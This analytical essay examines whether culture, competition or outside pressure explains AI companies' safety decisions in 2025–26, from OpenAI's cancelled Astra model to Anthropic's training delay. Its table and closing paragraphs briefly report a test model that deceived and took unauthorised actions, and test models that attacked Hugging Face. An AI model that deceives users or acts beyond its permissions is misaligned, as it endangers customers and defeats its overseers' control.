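David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view that the problem is culture rather than a missing rule, and that frontier labs need the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

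Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems after release and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Unlike the critics, he didn't accuse his colleagues of blaming users or of dividing the world into good and bad.

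Trial and error fits Schein's definition of a culture better than either of the two habits does. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and nothing terrible happened. If later launches also went well enough, staff would come to see releasing a model and then repairing it as the correct way to work, and would stop asking whether that suited a more dangerous product. Trial and error also describes what X and Meta did, since both corrected their chatbots only after an outcry.

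But competition also rewards trial and error, because a company that waits until it has found every problem will launch after its rivals. Robinson himself complained of a sprint from launch to launch. OpenAI was not relying on trial and error alone, however, since it had shelved Astra five days before his essay appeared.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced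 AI models to improve safety*.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These changes are harder to dismiss as publicity, because those people can't improve the next product while they are doing other work.

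Anthropic also fell short of its own proposals. Amodei wanted every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic promised to try 14 days.

How far the delay set Anthropic back is debatable. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks in a 26-week period, the other 20 weeks would bring as much progress as 40 weeks had the year before.

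Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That rise makes it hard to call the delay a sacrifice by shareholders, though a single day's price is a noisy measure and Amodei couldn't have known how the market would react.

A few days before the stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On the day itself, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices, where Coxon spoke. Nolan also mentions rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them at the time, and some experts thought some of the claims were overblown or mistaken. Even if the rumours were true, Amodei's statement that no security incident caused the delay could be accurate, because a discovery isn't an incident.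 But knowing about such a discovery could make anybody more careful about who might steal a model.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) took a commercial view of Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. He pointed out that even if the concern was genuine, Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which doesn't include sincerity as a factor, a developer with a comfortable lead is also more careful. But the model doesn't explain why the staff moved to safety work unless Anthropic's lead was larger than the few months Amodei described.

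*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way beliefs and incentives get mixed up. When a job candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a rival might copy the practice only to recruit engineers, but it would have that incentive because engineers cared about safety. Culture and competition would then both have caused the decision.

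### What outside pressure explains

| Case | Harm | Who or what the company blamed | What it changed | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2025–26 | Sexualised images of real people, including minors | Users | Threatened users, then limited the tools and blocked edits | Governments, a California investigation, publicity |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | A teenager's suicide | In court, his misuse and earlier risk factors | Added parental controls | A lawsuit, publicity |
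| Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Rules allowing romantic conversations with children | An error in its own rules | Revised the rules and restricted chatbots for teenagers | A Reuters report, senators |
| OpenAI's test models, 2026 | An attack on Hugging Face | Its own models | Paused training and added monitoring | Publicity, lawmakers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | The model | Cancelled the release | Earlier incidents and resignations |
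| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | None so far | Nobody | Delayed training, paused releases and moved staff | Protests, criticism from safety groups |

Outside pressure explains the timing of the first three cases well. X imposed its restrictions after growing complaints. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that California's attorney general was investigating the images. Three American senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, which would have harmed X far more than losing an image tool.

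According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X stopped Grok's account worldwide from editing pictures of real people, but stopped Grok from generating new pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where such images were illegal. A company that thought the images were wrong would have had no reason to allow them where they were legal, so X seems to have wanted only to obey the law.

Publicity was enough to make Meta retract rules that allowed its chatbots to engage romantically with children. It acted without a lawsuit or an order from a court or regulator, perhaps because there is no way to defend such rules to parents. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), sent the day after the Reuters report on the rules, Senator Josh Hawley demanded the company's records and complained that it had retracted the rules only once they came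 to light.

Pressure explains less about whom the companies blamed. X and Meta both faced angry senators and bad press, but X threatened its users and Meta admitted an error. The simplest explanation is that X had users it could blame and Meta didn't. OpenAI also blamed a user, but it did so in court, where it had a legal reason to. Two companies are too few to show that AI developers habitually blame users, and a carmaker facing a lawsuit would probably blame the driver too.

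The 2026 decisions are harder to attribute to any particular pressure. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but no regulator had ordered OpenAI to shelve Astra or Anthropic to wait. The general mood had changed, however, and Fortune (2026) described two leading companies competing to seem more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. When caution attracts customers, recruits and investors, it is hard to tell from a cautious decision what the people who made it believe.

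In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over a teenager's death by blaming the teenager's misuse. Ten months later, it cancelled one of its models. The company had the same chief executive and was in the same country, so national culture can't explain the difference. The incentives had changed, and so had the kind of harm. An agent that deceives its users puts every customer at risk, while the main risk from a lawsuit over one death is to the company's finances and reputation.

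The most informative cases would be harms that a company discovered privately and could have kept secret. Astra comes closest, because OpenAI's own researchers found the deception before any customer had used the model. But outsiders usually learn how a company handled such a discovery only if the company announces it or an employee talks. If another lab found the same fault last year and released its model anyway, it had good reason not to disclose it.
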